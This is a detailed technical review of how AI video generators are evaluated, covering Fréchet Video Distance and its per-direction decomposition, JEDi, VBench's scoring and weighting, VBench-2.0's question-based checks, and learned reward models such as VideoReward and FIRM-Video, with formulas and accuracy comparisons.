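A single FVD value doesn't show which features produced it. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, October 2026) describes a method for identifying them, based on another way of computing FVD. The points of the real Gaussian are moved to form the generated one, with as little total squared movement as possible. FVD is the average squared length of these moves.

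Squared lengths split neatly between perpendicular directions. A move of 3 along one axis and 1 along another has a squared length of 9 + 1 = 10, of which the first axis contributes 90%. For any direction w of length 1, Lee and Kim define

FD(w) = E[(w · (x − T(x)))²],

where x is a real point, T(x) is the place it moves to, and E is the average over all real points. Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these contributions add up exactly to FVD.

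Lee and Kim rebuilt Ge and colleagues' steady and flickering sets from 2,048 UCF-101 clips. They identified the ten directions that contribute most to the distance between the real and steady distorted clips, which describe damage to appearance, and the ten that contribute most to the distance between the steady and flickering clips, which describe flicker. They then measured how much of the distance between the real and flickering clips lay along each group of ten.

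With I3D and blur, 66% lay along the appearance directions and 27% along the flicker directions, compared with 18% and 61% for VideoMAE-v2. In I3D's feature space, flickering clips differ from real ones mostly in the same ways as steadily blurred clips do, so adding flicker raises the distance only a little. In VideoMAE-v2's space, flicker shifts the features mostly in directions that steady blur does not.

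The two groups of directions overlap, so some of the distance counts towards both shares. Without the overlap, the flicker directions add only 8% of the distance for I3D but 61% for VideoMAE-v2, which makes the contrast sharper. Stretching gives the same ordering, though less clearly for I3D, where the two shares are 65% and 50%.

Lee and Kim also applied these directions to 2,048 clips from ModelScope, a text-to-video generator from 2023. With I3D, 29% of the distance from real clips lay along the appearance directions for blur and 15% along the flicker directions. With VideoMAE-v2, just under 10% lay along each. The choice of network therefore affects the balance between the two for a real generator too. But the two groups together covered only 18% to 38% of the distance, depending on the network and the distortion. Most of the distance came from something other than blur, stretching or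 flicker, and Lee and Kim don't identify it.

Lee and Kim's work on images raises doubts about set distances in general. Giving the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 more steps to remove noise improved its scores from ImageReward, a learned reward model, but raised (worsened) its FID against COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Two thirds of that increase lay along a single direction, which Lee and Kim link to simpler compositions, as the images moved towards single subjects and away from COCO's cluttered scenes. Extra steps improved FID against two sets of face photographs. A set distance measures resemblance to whichever real set the researchers chose, and viewers may not see a difference from that set as a flaw.

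### Alternative distances

Researchers have tried changing the network, the formula or both. Unterthiner and colleagues proposed the Kernel Video Distance alongside FVD. It uses the same I3D features but doesn't fit Gaussians to them. On the same comparisons, it agreed with raters 69.4% of the time and FVD 71.9%. *Fréchet Video Motion Distance* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the Gaussian formula but applies it to the speeds and accelerations of points tracked through each clip.

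Luo and colleagues changed both parts. Their measure, JEDi, takes its features from V-JEPA, a network that learned to predict an abstract description of hidden parts of a video and then had further training on Something-Something-v2. In place of the Gaussian formula, JEDi uses the average similarity between pairs of clips:

MMD² = avg k(real, real′) + avg k(generated, generated′) − 2 · avg k(real, generated).

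Here k(a, b) is the squared dot product of two clips' features. If the two sets come from the same distribution, the three terms cancel, apart from sampling error.

One argument for JEDi is that it doesn't assume video features follow a Gaussian distribution. Luo and colleagues confirmed with statistical tests on 11 datasets that they don't. But with this choice of k, JEDi depends only on the average products of pairs of features, which the mean and covariance determine. Like FVD, it therefore can't detect differences between distributions that have the same mean and covariance.

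JEDi's practical advantages are clearer. Its value stabilized after 700 to 800 clips in the test where FVD needed more than 4,000. It also correctly increased in response to light blur. When Luo and colleagues slightly blurred a set of real test clips, their JEDi distance from the real training clips rose from 0.41 to 0.63, while their FVD fell from 64.7 to 60.4, as if blur had made them more realistic.

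To compare the measures with human judgment, Luo and colleagues applied four distortions to real clips: heavy blur, medium blur, stretching, and "salt and pepper" noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. Twenty raters compared the results in pairs, and the researchers turned their votes into a badness score for each distortion. For each measure, the researchers then computed the cosine similarity between these four scores and the measure's four distances. A value of 100% means the scores and distances have the same proportions.

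| Features | Formula | Human actions (UCF-101) | Sky videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | Gaussian (FVD) | 31.3% | 58.1% |
| I3D | Average similarity | 22.4% | 67.2% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | Gaussian | 55.7% | 79.1% |
| V-JEPA | Gaussian | 74.6% | 86.3% |
| V-JEPA | Average similarity (JEDi) | 79.0% | 78.4% |

The choice of network matters much more than the choice of distance formula. With V-JEPA features, the old Gaussian formula does slightly worse than JEDi on videos of human actions and better on videos of skies.

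The published votes imply that a useless measure, one that gave all four distortions the same distance, would score about 72% on human actions and 96% on skies. JEDi beats that by just a few points on human actions and falls well short of it on skies, where two raters agreed only 54% of the time. FVD's low figures still show that it penalises the wrong distortions most. On human actions, raters preferred salt and pepper noise to heavy blur 95% of the time, but the distances based on I3D rose most for that noise. The test also used distorted real clips, so it can't show how well JEDi ranks generators.

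### FVD in 2026

FVD is still used, usually alongside other measures. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, includes it among the standard metrics. *GibbsLens* (2026), on camera control, reports it together with the distance based on tracked points and a learned reward model. *Perceptual Refinement of an End-to-End Video Streaming Pipeline via Generative AI Layers* (2026) uses the tracked-point distance instead of FVD to check consistency over time. Some papers use JEDi, including *Ctrl-Crash* and *Towards Efficient Real-Time Video Motion Transfer via Generative Time Series Modeling* (2025). *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026) counts FVD among the automatic metrics that dominate the literature, but says these metrics correlate weakly with human judgement and itself relies on human evaluation.

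Rahimi, Gerard and colleagues (2026), in *MAD*, report FVD only "for completeness", in an appendix, because they find that it correlates poorly with perceived quality and realistic motion in complex driving scenes. *Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* had found FVD most useful for comparing slightly different variants of one architecture, but Rahimi and colleagues rely on human votes even for that kind of comparison. They trained a driving-video generator in two stages, first motion and then appearance, and compared it with the same base model trained in the ordinary way. Raters preferred the two-stage version 29 times to 16 for the smaller model and 33 times to 15 for the larger.

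## Benchmarks that measure one quality at a time

VBench, unlike FVD, scores each quality separately. Seven of its 16 scores, called dimensions, measure the video alone, and nine measure how well it matches the prompt. In 2023 the scores agreed well with people's judgments of each quality. VBench's leaderboard also combines them into one total, but agreement on each quality doesn't guarantee that the total agrees with overall preference.

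### How VBench computes its scores

Subject consistency measures whether, say, a cow still looks like the same cow at the end of a clip. An image network called DINO turns each frame t into a list of numbers d_t, scaled so that the dot product of two lists is 1 for identical frames and lower for frames that look different. For a clip of T frames, Huang and colleagues define

S = 1/(T − 1) · Σ ½ · (d_1 · d_t + d_(t−1) · d_t),

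where the sum runs from the second frame to the last. Comparing each frame with the first catches slow drift, and comparing it with the one before catches sudden jumps. Suppose a clip has three frames. The second has a similarity of 0.9 with the first, and the third has 0.7 with the first and 0.8 with the second. The two later frames then contribute 0.9 and 0.75, and the clip scores 0.825. Background consistency uses the same formula with features from CLIP, a network that matches images with text.

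The flicker score takes the mean absolute error (MAE) between neighbouring frames, which is the average change in pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255. It averages this error over all frames and clips and rescales it:

flicker score = (255 − average MAE) / 255.

If pixels change by 5 levels on average from one frame to the next, the flicker score is 98.0%. An example with mild flicker scores 99.68% and one with serious flicker 96.01%, so even obvious flicker lowers the score by only a few points. The formula also counts movement as flicker, so VBench uses still scenes and discards clips in which an optical flow estimator detects motion.

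To measure smoothness, VBench deletes every second frame and has a frame-interpolation network recreate them from the rest. The score depends on the error between the recreated and the deleted frames. The network fills in frames as if things moved in a straight line or a gentle curve over a few frames, so a sudden jump causes a large error. Huang and colleagues also intend this to test physical plausibility, but it covers only very short stretches of time, so a video of a person gliding smoothly through a wall can score well.

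Dynamic degree is the share of a generator's clips that VBench classes as moving rather than static. VBench estimates how far pixels move between frames and classes each clip by the average of the largest 5% of these displacements, so that a small moving object counts even in a large still scene. A clip that barely qualifies as moving raises the score as much as one with a lot of motion.

VBench's last two measures of the video itself score each frame separately. One predictor rates beauty from 0 to 10, and another rates technical quality from 0 to 100, with deductions for blur, noise and over-exposure. VBench rescales the ratings and averages them over the frames, so shuffling the frames would not change either score.

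The nine scores for prompt match rely on other networks that detect objects, write captions or recognise actions. For "a person is barbequing", an action classifier processes 16 frames, and the clip passes if the requested action is among the five highest-scoring labels and scores above 0.85.

### From 16 scores to one total

AISBench's *VBench 1.0*, the documentation of a testing tool that follows VBench's official script, describes how the dimensions combine. Each score is first rescaled to

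(score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum),

and a weighted average then gives one score for video quality and one for prompt match. The leaderboard's code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and tools, lists the constants. Quality counts four times as much as prompt match, so the total is (4 × quality + prompt match) / 5.

| Dimension | Minimum | Maximum | Weight in its group | Share of total |
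|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | 0.146 | 1 | 1 | 12.3% |
| Background consistency | 0.262 | 1 | 1 | 12.3% |
| Flicker | 0.629 | 1 | 1 | 12.3% |
| Smoothness | 0.706 | 0.998 | 1 | 12.3% |
| Dynamic degree | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 6.2% |
| Aesthetic quality | 0 | 1 | 1 | 12.3% |
| Imaging quality | 0 | 1 | 1 | 12.3% |
| Each of the nine prompt-match scores | varies | varies | 1 | 2.2% |

Subject consistency counts more than five times as much as showing the requested action. A still clip does well on all of the first four rows, which make up almost half of the total.

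Most of the non-zero minimums in the table come from clips that no working generator would produce. For subject consistency, Huang and colleagues joined random frames from different videos, and for smoothness they used random noise. Real generators therefore score close together near the top of these scales. A dimension's influence on the ranking depends on both its weight and how far apart the generators score. Among the four generators that VBench tested in 2023, rescaled subject consistency varied by 7 points and dynamic degree by 47.5. Even at half weight, dynamic degree separated their quality scores more than any other dimension did.

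### The validation of 2023

Huang and colleagues tested the scores on LaVie, ModelScope, VideoCrafter and CogVideo. They generated five clips per prompt with each generator and compared every pair of generators, which gives about 3,000 comparisons for a dimension with 100 prompts. Raters judged one dimension at a time. When asked about Van Gogh style, for example, they had to ignore flicker. They could choose either clip or call a tie.

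The raters first labelled 60 trial samples, and the researchers discussed every wrong label with them. During the main task, annotators checked a fifth of each batch of 60 and sent the batch back if more than 10% of the labels were wrong.

For each dimension, the researchers computed every generator's win ratio twice, once from the raters' choices and once from VBench's scores for the same clips. The correlation between the two sets of ratios was above 0.9 for 11 of the 16 dimensions. It was highest for smoothness (0.998) and lowest for colour (0.61), with 0.89 for flicker and 0.82 for dynamic degree.

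Huang and colleagues call these figures Spearman correlations, but with four generators and no ties, Spearman's coefficient can only be a multiple of 0.2. For subject consistency and flicker, applying Pearson's formula to their published win ratios gives the reported values. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and four points often lie near one by chance. For unrelated, normally distributed values, every Pearson correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely, so one in ten would exceed 0.8. Fifteen of the 16 dimensions exceeded 0.8, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

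However, a high correlation across four generators doesn't show that a score measures the quality it is named after. If one generator is better than another at most things, a score for any one of those things will seem to predict the rest. In the published win ratios, VBench's aesthetic score has a correlation of 0.96 with people's judgments of flicker, compared with 0.89 for the flicker score itself, even though the aesthetic score rates each frame separately and can't detect flicker.

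There is also a gap between what the study validated and what the leaderboard uses. The study correlated win ratios, while the leaderboard combines average scores, and the two can produce different rankings, as they do for subject consistency:

| Generator | Average score | Win ratio from VBench scores | Win ratio from raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaVie | 91.4% | 67.9% | 70.0% |
| ModelScope | 89.9% | 49.1% | 56.3% |
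| CogVideo | 92.2% | 58.3% | 53.3% |
| VideoCrafter | 86.2% | 24.7% | 20.4% |

CogVideo has the best average, but raters put it third. Pearson's correlation between the two columns of win ratios is 0.97, while Spearman's correlation between the averages and the raters' ratios is only 0.4. Averages and win ratios can rank generators differently because a few very bad clips lower a generator's average more than its win ratio. If one generator scores 0.95 on nine prompts and 0.50 on the tenth, and another scores 0.92 on all ten, the first wins nine of the ten comparisons but has the lower average (0.905).

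### From separate qualities to overall preference

None of the 16 questions asked raters which clip they preferred overall, so the study did not test whether the total score agrees with overall preference. Good agreement on each dimension would imply good agreement on the total only if several further assumptions held.

To capture human preference fully, a benchmark's dimensions would have to cover everything that matters to viewers. VBench has 16 dimensions, but none of them scores mistakes such as a hand with six fingers or a dropped glass that hangs in the air. Two generators could tie on all 16 even if one made such mistakes in half its clips.

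The weights would also have to match viewers' priorities. Suppose one generator scores 0.70 for quality and a perfect 1 for prompt match, and another scores 0.85 and 0.50. The totals are 0.76 and 0.78, so the second generator ranks higher even though it matches the prompt far less well. Huang and colleagues themselves argued against single-number evaluations because some users care most about flicker and others about the prompt. EvalCrafter, a 700-prompt benchmark from the same period, instead fitted its metric weights to human ratings. Fitted weights have a firmer basis, but they reflect the priorities of those raters and the instructions they received.

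A weighted sum also lets a gain in one quality make up for a loss in another at a fixed rate. In VBench's total, a sharper picture can compensate for a subject that changes shape, but a viewer may reject the clip however sharp it is. The dimensions affect each other too. Huang and colleagues found that generators with more consistent clips tended to produce less movement. LaVie did well on consistency and poorly on dynamic degree, which measures movement, while VideoCrafter did the opposite. A generator can therefore gain on several dimensions at once by producing clips with less movement.

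People judge whole clips, but VBench measures many dimensions on different prompts, and therefore on different clips. Suppose two generators each fail on smoothness in 20% of clips and on prompt match in 20%. If the two faults always occur in the same clips for the first generator and never do for the second, 80% of the first's clips are free of both faults, compared with 60% of the second's. Most users would prefer the first, although the two generators have identical averages on both dimensions.

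### VBench on the generators of 2026

Inbasekar and colleagues also ran VBench on the 300 clips from their human study, so its ranking can be compared with overall human preference. Only six VBench dimensions can be used on clips made from prompts outside the benchmark, and all six rate the video without considering the prompt. The table gives the scores on these dimensions and the quality score calculated with the leaderboard's constants.

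| Generator (in raters' order) | VBench rank | Quality score | Subject | Background | Smoothness | Dynamic degree | Aesthetic | Imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 1 | 0.815 | 0.882 | 0.929 | 0.983 | 0.88 | 0.651 | 0.675 |
| Kling 2.6 Pro | 4 | 0.792 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 0.981 | 0.90 | 0.621 | 0.578 |
| Wan 2.2 A14B | 3 | 0.793 | 0.875 | 0.928 | 0.971 | 0.96 | 0.599 | 0.615 |
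| LTX-2 | 5 | 0.780 | 0.853 | 0.911 | 0.976 | 1.00 | 0.577 | 0.578 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 2 | 0.798 | 0.884 | 0.919 | 0.987 | 0.98 | 0.592 | 0.590 |
| Wan 2.1 1.3B | 6 | 0.769 | 0.875 | 0.916 | 0.969 | 0.96 | 0.566 | 0.539 |

VBench put 11 of the 15 pairs of generators in the same order as the raters, which gives the rank correlation of 0.60 mentioned earlier (p = 0.21). Two of its four errors were on pairs that raters clearly separated. It ranked Kling, the raters' second choice, fourth, behind both HunyuanVideo and Wan 2.2.

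Inbasekar and colleagues blame saturation, meaning that modern generators score too close to the top of the scale to be told apart. They write that all three consistency measures (subject, background and smoothness) lie near 0.97 to 0.99, but in their table this is true only of smoothness. The smoothness scores are indeed saturated, since the real videos that Huang and colleagues used for reference averaged 0.982.

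The newer generators score 0.85 to 0.88 on subject consistency, lower than the 0.91 that LaVie scored in 2023. They had different prompts and made longer clips with more movement, all of which can lower the similarity between frames, so the lower scores don't mean that they are worse. The scores do show that subject consistency is far from its ceiling.

VBench's scores fall in a narrow range. The gap between the best and worst generator is 0.031 for subject consistency, 0.019 for background consistency and 0.018 for smoothness. When Gemini graded smoothness on a five-point scale, its grades covered 22% of the scale, about 12 times as much as VBench's scores did. Inbasekar and colleagues conclude that noise swamps VBench's small differences, but their comparison gives no error margins for VBench's scores. A narrow range can still separate generators if the noise is smaller than the differences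 between them.

To check Gemini's grades for prompt match, the study also used an embedding model, which turns a prompt and a clip into lists of numbers whose similarity can be measured. The generators' average similarity scores ran from 0.468 to 0.500, a range as narrow as VBench's for subject consistency, but they ranked the generators almost exactly as Gemini's grades did, with a correlation of 0.94. VBench's narrowly spread scores also seem to carry information, since its rankings for subject consistency and smoothness each have a correlation of about 0.7 with Gemini's.

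Kling fell to fourth place for a different reason. HunyuanVideo leads Kling because of dynamic degree, on which the scores are well spread out. VBench classed 49 of HunyuanVideo's 50 clips as moving and 45 of Kling's. One more moving clip would have put Kling ahead of Wan 2.2, which leads it by only 0.0004, and four more would have put it second. VBench's ranking on dynamic degree has no correlation with Gemini's, and raters' two favourite generators have the lowest scores.

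When dynamic degree is excluded, the remaining five dimensions reproduce the raters' three groups, and the rank correlation rises from 0.60 to 0.83. Six generators are too few to justify removing dynamic degree from VBench, especially since it is meant to stop generators from winning with still clips. But when nearly every clip moves, a generator scores higher by getting its last few clips over the threshold, whether or not the movement suits the prompt.

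The comparison also put VBench at a disadvantage because the raters judged faithfulness to the prompt, not polish, and none of the six dimensions takes the prompt into account. A single number, the embedding model's similarity between prompt and clip, has a rank correlation of 0.89 with the raters' order. The full VBench includes a similar measure, but this run had to leave it out. The result of 0.60 is therefore a poor guide to how well VBench's full total would agree with people, or how well its quality score would agree with raters who could consider polish.

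Resolution may also matter. According to Inbasekar and colleagues, VBench's networks shrink frames to 224 × 224 pixels. In a frame 1,920 pixels wide, a hand 40 pixels across would shrink to about 5 pixels, too few to show whether its fingers are right. Better weights or more clips would not restore that detail.

### Questions instead of formulas

In *VBench-2.0*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) also considered some of VBench's dimensions close to saturation. They built a second benchmark around what they call intrinsic faithfulness, meaning whether a clip obeys physics, common sense and human anatomy and follows complex prompts. It has 18 dimensions, and for many of them a vision-language model answers questions about the clip.

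For a simple visual change, the benchmark uses several overlapping yes-or-no questions. If a river should turn from blue to brown, the model has to determine whether the river is mostly blue at first, is mostly brown at the end, and changes colour. Depending on the dimension, the clip either is scored by the share of correct answers or gets the point only if all are correct.

Evaluating longer stories and interactions between people takes two steps. The vision-language model first describes the clip, with instructions to focus on, for example, what two people do to each other. A text-only language model then checks whether the description matches the prompt or another reference. Zheng and colleagues separate the steps because they find language models better than vision-language models at reasoning about a plot. But the second model receives only the description, so it can't detect an error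 the description omits, such as a cup passing through a table.

VBench-2.0 keeps specialised tools where they seem more reliable. Three detectors, trained on 150,000 frames of real and generated people, check for deformed hands, faces and bodies, and point tracking identifies camera movements. For mechanics, GPT-4o describes in advance what a viewer should see, so the questions concern visible events and not abstract laws. The benchmark first drops clips whose opening doesn't match the prompt. This keeps the physics score separate from prompt match, but a generator that often gets the opening wrong has its physics scored on fewer clips.

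Inbasekar and colleagues ran the anatomy detectors on their clips. Wan 2.2 scored highest (0.879) and Kling lowest (0.802). When Gemini graded how natural the people looked, Veo ranked first and Wan 2.1 last. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.49. Nobody asked raters about anatomy separately, so the study can't show which ranking is better.

Inbasekar and colleagues warn that a model asked a yes-or-no question about whether the physics is correct tends to say yes unless the failure is glaring. They base this on earlier research on language models as judges and don't give a rate for video. In the river example, all three answers should be yes for a correct clip, so a judge that always said yes would give full marks to every clip, including one in which the river stayed blue.

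Redundant questions protect against random errors but not against this bias. Suppose a judge wrongly answers yes 30% of the time. If the river stays blue, the correct answer to two of the three questions is no. The clip would pass 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) if the judge's errors were independent, but 30% of the time if both came from mistaking the river for brown. Adding a question that should get a no when the clip is correct, such as whether the river is still blue at the end, would expose a judge that answers yes to everything.

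A yes-or-no answer also can't distinguish between two clips that both pass. This is why Inbasekar and colleagues use grades from 1 to 5, but grades can bunch near the top. For colour harmony, Gemini gave all six generators average grades between 4.59 and 4.86.

Grades from a vision-language model also vary between runs. In Gemini's second run, a clip's average grade for a single quality changed by a mean of 0.44 points, which is a large change for anyone choosing between two clips. These changes mostly cancelled out over 50 prompts and all the qualities, and no generator's overall average moved by more than about 0.05.

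Replacing the judge can change the ranking on a single quality even when the overall order stays the same. On the 20 prompts that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded, their rankings of the six generators had a correlation of 0.94 for faithfulness to the prompt, 0.37 for whether objects persist, and −0.03 for composition and framing. A developer could therefore get opposite answers from the two judges about whether a generator needs work on composition.

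## How learned reward models are built and how often they match people

A learned reward model is trained on people's recorded judgments to weigh the different qualities of a video, whereas a benchmark like VBench combines its scores with weights that its developers chose. Developers build most of these models by further training a general vision-language model on clips that people have judged. The designs differ in what the raters supply (grades, yes-or-no answers or choices between two clips) and in whether the model writes anything before it gives a score. How often a model matches people also depends on how closely the clips resemble its training clips.

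### Learning from grades and checklists

VideoScore, from 2024, was trained by regression to reduce the squared difference between its scores and raters' grades. It outputs five scores, and their average serves as the overall score. According to Liu and colleagues, its training clips were one to three seconds long and came mostly from generators older than OpenAI's Sora.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, objected that such a model doesn't reveal how it trades one quality against another. Their annotators answered up to 64 yes-or-no questions about each of 33,000 clips, about 30,000 of them from three open generators and the rest real. The annotators' answers were consistent 89% of the time. A vision-language model then learned to answer the questions, and the reward is a weighted sum of its answers:

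R = Σ w_i · x_i,

where x_i is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. Xu and colleagues fitted the weights to people's choices in 1,795 pairs of clips. The fit amounts to a Bradley-Terry model in which each clip's strength is its weighted sum. Suppose three questions have weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. A clip with a yes on the first and third gets 1.1, and a clip with a yes on only the second gets 0.5. The formula predicts that people choose the first clip about 65% of the time, and a developer can see which answers produced the gap.

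VisionReward uses the same weights for every clip. *MJ-VIDEO* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a model whose weights vary by clip, because coherence matters more in a sports video and safety more in a cartoon. The model scores 28 criteria in five groups, and two small networks set the weights of the criteria and the groups after the model processes the clip and the prompt.

Xu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 72.1% for VisionReward and 54.9% for VideoScore on 1,000 pairs from their own benchmark, without ties. But the test clips came from the same three generators as VisionReward's training clips. The gap was smaller on GenAI-Bench, a benchmark from another team, where VisionReward scored 74.4% and VideoScore 71.4%. PickScore, a reward model for still images, scored higher than both there, at 75.4%.

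### VideoReward and learning from pairs

VideoReward, from January 2025, learns mainly from people's choices between two clips. Liu and colleagues built its 182,000 pairs by giving 16,000 prompts to 12 generators. Six of the generators date from 2023 or January 2024. The other six date from March to September 2024 and produced about 82% of the clips in the pairs. The two clips in a pair always come from different generators, so the model may partly learn which generators people tend to prefer.

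The annotators also graded every clip from 1 to 5, so Liu and colleagues could directly compare training on grades with training on choices between clips. They trained one model on the grades by regression and another on the choices with the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, using increasing amounts of the data. The model trained on choices was consistently more accurate on pairs with new prompts. Annotators could prefer one of two clips they had graded equally, and regression on grades cannot learn that preference.

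The table compares four versions of the model on VideoGen-RewardBench, which Liu and colleagues built from newer clips. "Without ties" covers only the pairs in which people chose a winner. "With ties" covers all pairs and uses the tie margin that maximizes accuracy on the test pairs.

| Version | Overall, without ties | Overall, with ties | Visual quality, with ties | Motion quality, without ties |
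|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on grades | 70.16% | 58.39% | 54.23% | 65.56% |
| Choices, ordinary Bradley-Terry | 72.58% | 61.22% | 52.33% | 73.50% |
| Choices, Bradley-Terry with ties | 73.39% | 61.50% | 60.52% | 72.40% |
| The same, with separate quality scores | 73.59% | 61.26% | 59.68% | 74.70% |

Switching from grades to choices raised overall accuracy by 2.4 points with ties excluded, motion accuracy by 8 points, and text alignment accuracy by less than a point.

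The third version also learns from ties. It uses the Rao-Kupper model described earlier, with e^r as a clip's strength:

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + θ·e^(r_B)) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B − ln θ).

The formula Liu and colleagues print has θ multiplying the wrong term in the probability that A wins, so the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie don't add up to 1. They set θ to 5. *Reward Lightning*, a July 2026 method for faster video generation, uses the same value to train its reward model.

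| Reward gap | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| 1 | 35% | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 60% | 38% | 3% |
| 3 | 80% | 19% | 1% |

Training penalises the model by the negative log of the probability it gave to the raters' verdict. For a tied pair, the penalty is 0.41 if the rewards are equal and 1.66 if they differ by 3, so training pulls the two rewards together. The ordinary formula has no term for ties, and the model trained with it often gave tied clips very different rewards. Learning from ties improved accuracy on visual quality, with ties included, by 8 points, but improved overall accuracy by less than one point.

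The last version changes when the model computes its scores. A common design computes all scores at the end of the input, after the model has processed both the clip and the prompt. The same clip can then get a different visual quality score with a different prompt, a problem Liu and colleagues call context leakage. A sharp, well-lit clip of a cat might lose points for visual quality because the prompt asked for a dog, and would then lose points again for text alignment.

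VideoReward's input starts with the clip, followed by a marker for visual quality, a marker for motion quality, the prompt, and a marker for text alignment. The model computes each score at its marker using only information from earlier positions, so the prompt cannot affect the two quality scores. This ordering barely changed overall accuracy, which rose by 0.2 points without ties and fell by 0.2 with them. Its main benefit is that each score is easier to interpret.

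### Older and newer clips

Liu and colleagues tested the models on two benchmarks. GenAI-Bench has 1,891 pairs of clips, mostly from older generators and lasting 2 to 2.5 seconds. VideoGen-RewardBench has 26,457 pairs of 4- to 6-second clips from 12 newer generators, and annotators labelled each pair for visual quality, motion quality, text alignment and overall quality.

| Model | GenAI-Bench, without ties | GenAI-Bench, with ties | VideoGen-RewardBench, without ties | VideoGen-RewardBench, with ties |
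|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 49.84% | 33.67% | 50.30% | 41.86% |
| VideoScore | 71.69% | 49.03% | 50.22% | 41.80% |
| VisionReward | 72.41% | 51.56% | 67.59% | 56.77% |
| VideoReward | 72.89% | 49.41% | 73.59% | 61.26% |

On the newer clips, VideoReward's accuracy is 73.59% when ties are excluded and 61.26% when they are included. The random scores imply that about 17% of the pairs are ties. Getting 73.59% of the other 83% right and every tie wrong would give 61.2%, so even the best tie margin added almost nothing to overall accuracy.

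Ties matter much more for motion. With ties included, random scores, VideoScore and VisionReward are all about 59% accurate on motion. This suggests that people called about 59% of the pairs ties, and that these scores are most accurate when the margin is wide enough to count every pair as a tie. VideoReward reaches 66.03%, only 7 points more. Its 74.70% accuracy on motion without ties covers only the remaining pairs, roughly 41%, in which people saw a clear difference.

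VideoScore fell from 71.69% on the older clips to 50.22% on the newer ones, no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues argue that reward models trained on old clips penalise glitches that newer generators have largely eliminated, and miss fine detail and longer movements. For example, a score that detects melting picks the right clip when the image melts in only one of them, but is little help when it melts in neither.

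The changes in accuracy between the two benchmarks fit a mismatch between training clips and test clips. VideoReward did slightly better on the newer benchmark, and VisionReward, which was trained on somewhat newer clips than VideoScore, lost only 5 points. The benchmarks also differ in their labels, which come from votes on a public site for GenAI-Bench and from paid annotators with detailed guidelines for VideoGen-RewardBench. However, noisier labels or harder pairs would have lowered every model's accuracy, including VideoReward's.

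The mismatch affects VideoReward too. Liu and colleagues got 72.89% on GenAI-Bench by using only its text alignment score, because the older clips' visual quality and motion differed so much from its training data. In *Plan-and-Verify Video Reward Reasoning with Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph Grounding*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran VideoReward on MJ-Bench-Video, a benchmark by Tong and colleagues with clips from older generators such as Open-Sora and Stable Video Diffusion, and its accuracy was 51.6%. The highest figure in their comparison is 71.6%, for an updated VideoScore, which they took from an earlier paper. A reward model can therefore do badly on clips that are older or newer than its training data.

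Developers respond by collecting new labels. *GenRM-Flow* (November 2026) has 84,597 pairs from ten generators, including the recent Kling 3.0. It excludes ties and pairs on which annotators disagreed too much. Discarding them makes the training data cleaner but also raises the measured accuracy, as explained earlier.

### Models that write before they score

VideoReward outputs only numbers, but several later models first write out reasons or checks. VideoScore2 (September 2025) writes an explanation and a grade for each of three qualities: visual quality, physical plausibility and match with the prompt. UnifiedReward, introduced in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025), began as a single reward model for both images and video. A later version, UnifiedReward-Think, reasons about several qualities before choosing between two clips.

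UnifiedReward-Flex, from February 2026, adapts its criteria to each input. According to *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026), it was trained on reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote for 45,000 image pairs and 45,000 video pairs. It gives a preference between two clips rather than a score for each, so comparing every pair among eight clips takes 28 runs, while a model that scores clips separately needs eight.

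Written reasons can still miss things. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FIRM-Video*, point out that free-form reasoning may skip a brief action or justify a grade after the fact. Their method makes a checklist first, has a model check each item against the clip, and only then computes a score. For the match with the prompt, a language model splits the prompt into yes-or-no questions and gives each an importance m from 1 to 5. The score is the share of importance that the clip earns:

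s = Σ m_i · z_i / Σ m_i,

where z_i is 1 if the clip meets requirement i and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the prompt is "a red-haired woman pours tea, then sits down". The woman and the pouring might each have an importance of 5, sitting down 3 and the red hair 2. If she never sits down, the clip scores 12/15, or 0.8, which the method then converts to a grade from 1 to 5.

To build the checklist for physical plausibility, a vision-language model first lists the objects and actions visible in the clip. It doesn't see the prompt, so the prompt can't bias the list. A second model writes questions about each item, such as whether an object keeps its structure. This model does see the prompt, so that it can avoid questions that would penalize something the user requested, such as a flying whale. The model that checks the clip sees neither the prompt nor the importance ratings.

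Running several large models on every clip takes a lot of computation, so Zhang and colleagues ran the procedure once on 29,348 clips and trained a smaller model, FIRM-Video-8B, on the resulting explanations and grades. It processes eight frames and writes an explanation and a grade in one pass, without making a checklist. On 250 clips graded by experts, the full procedure's grades differed from the experts' by an average of 0.73 points on the five-point scale, and the smaller model's by 0.78.

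Kim and colleagues' model still checks separate claims when it scores a clip. It first lists objects and events, with start and end times for the events. It then splits the prompt into claims such as "the cat is black" and marks each as supported, partly supported or contradicted. On a benchmark by VideoScore2's developers, the model's prompt-match scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.57 with human grades, compared with 0.45 for VideoReward and 0.60 for VideoScore2, which had the advantage of being tested by its own developers' standards.

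### Written grades and ties

A model that writes a grade often gives both clips in a pair the same one. In *RewardVerse*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) had the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B grade the clips in 240 pairs, and its written grades differed in only 58. It was right in 93% of those, or about 54 pairs, which is less than a quarter of all 240.

Tang and colleagues then replaced the written grade with an average of the grades from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If it gives 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5, the clip scores 4.4. With these scores, the model rated the two clips differently in 239 of the 240 pairs and got 79.5% of them right. The probabilities already contained information about many differences between clips that the written grades didn't show.

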